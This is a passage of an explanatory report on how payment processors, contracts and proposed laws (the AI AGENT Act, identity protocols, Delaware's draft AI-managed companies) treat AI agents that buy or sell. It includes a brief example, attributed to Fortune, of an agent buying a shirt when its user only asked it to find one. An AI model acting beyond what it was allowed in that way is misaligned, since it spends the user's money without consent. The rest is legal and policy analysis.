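Processors' published requirements mostly assume that a person opens the account. Stripe's guide to identity verification covers the business, the person opening the account and the beneficial owners, and has no separate category for an AI agent. If Ana gives an agent her login, Stripe's terms let Stripe treat the agent's instructions as coming from her shop. She probably hasn't broken the ban on transferring the account if she still owns the business and remains its representative.

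The law is less clear when an agent accepts the terms. The law firm Fenwick warns that if an agent can't form a binding contract for its user, the platform's terms may not bind the user. It suggests that developers build agents that pause and show the terms to a human, or at least record the terms they accepted. A processor relies on the contract to recover the money from disputed sales from the merchant. A US court would probably hold a company to terms that it told its software to accept, because nearly every state's electronic transactions law recognises contracts made by electronic agents. A company that never asked for the account would have a better defence.

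Meow distinguishes the account holder from the agent more explicitly. On a marketing page, it recommends that ownership and verification stay with the company and its authorised representatives. This is sensible advice but not a contract term, so a processor that wants the same arrangement would need to put it in its own agreement.

### Proposals for agents that buy

Most recent work on agents' identities concerns agents that spend money. Ramp, Mercury and other companies now issue corporate cards for agents, with spending limits and approval rules, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). Ant International offers a business account that agents can use under set permissions, as described in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

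When an AI agent buys something, the card or account already belongs to a customer, so any dispute is about what that customer allowed. Fortune (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a shirt when its user only asked it to find one. The payment records show the charge but not what the user asked for. When an agent sells something, the processor instead needs to know who will repay the customers.

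Two proposals deal with the buyer's problem:

- **The AI AGENT Act.** Senator Mark Warner introduced this bill in July 2026. It defines a kind of agent that acts for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and generally requires such agents to keep real-time records of what they do.
- **Identity protocols.** In October 2026 Proof and Circle said they would demonstrate how open identity and payment protocols can help businesses trust agents' transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026).

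Either could help settle who authorised a purchase. A merchant's processor could adopt a permission that a verified person can revoke, but it would also need that person to accept responsibility for the merchant's debts.

### Delaware's proposed AI companies

A Delaware General Assembly bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose legal manager is an AI agent. These companies could exist only within a supervised trial of about 30 months. The bill was still a draft in November 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), and Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to take it up in 2027.

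Each AIC would have one owner, called its member, which could not be another AIC. The draft provides for a human representative of the member. The member would have to show that it could shut the agent down, and that the AIC would hold a minimum amount of cash and own assets worth at least that much more than its debts. The law would presume that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts, so the AIC couldn't easily argue that software has no intentions.

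John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to take part. The member would lose that protection if it underfunded the company or used it for fraud or wilful violations of law, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. In ordinary disputes, a processor could therefore rely on the AIC's capital but not on the member's own assets. The processor would still want a reserve, because the AIC could spend its cash after the check.

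The draft would also make the human hard to find in public records. Only a Delaware entity, such as a company, could apply for the trial and become the AIC's member, and the AIC's public certificate would name that entity. The certificate couldn't include the human representative's name, which would go to the registered agent, the firm that accepts legal papers for the AIC. Many records that participants give the state would also be exempt from public disclosure. But every AIC would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase in its name, so a processor would know to ask who is behind it.

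A bank opening an account for an AIC would have to record a person who controls it. Software can't fill that role under federal rules, even if Delaware makes it the manager. The member's representative seems the closest fit, but the draft gives that person authority to act for the member, not to run the AIC. FinCEN or the banks would have to decide whether that authority amounts to enough control.
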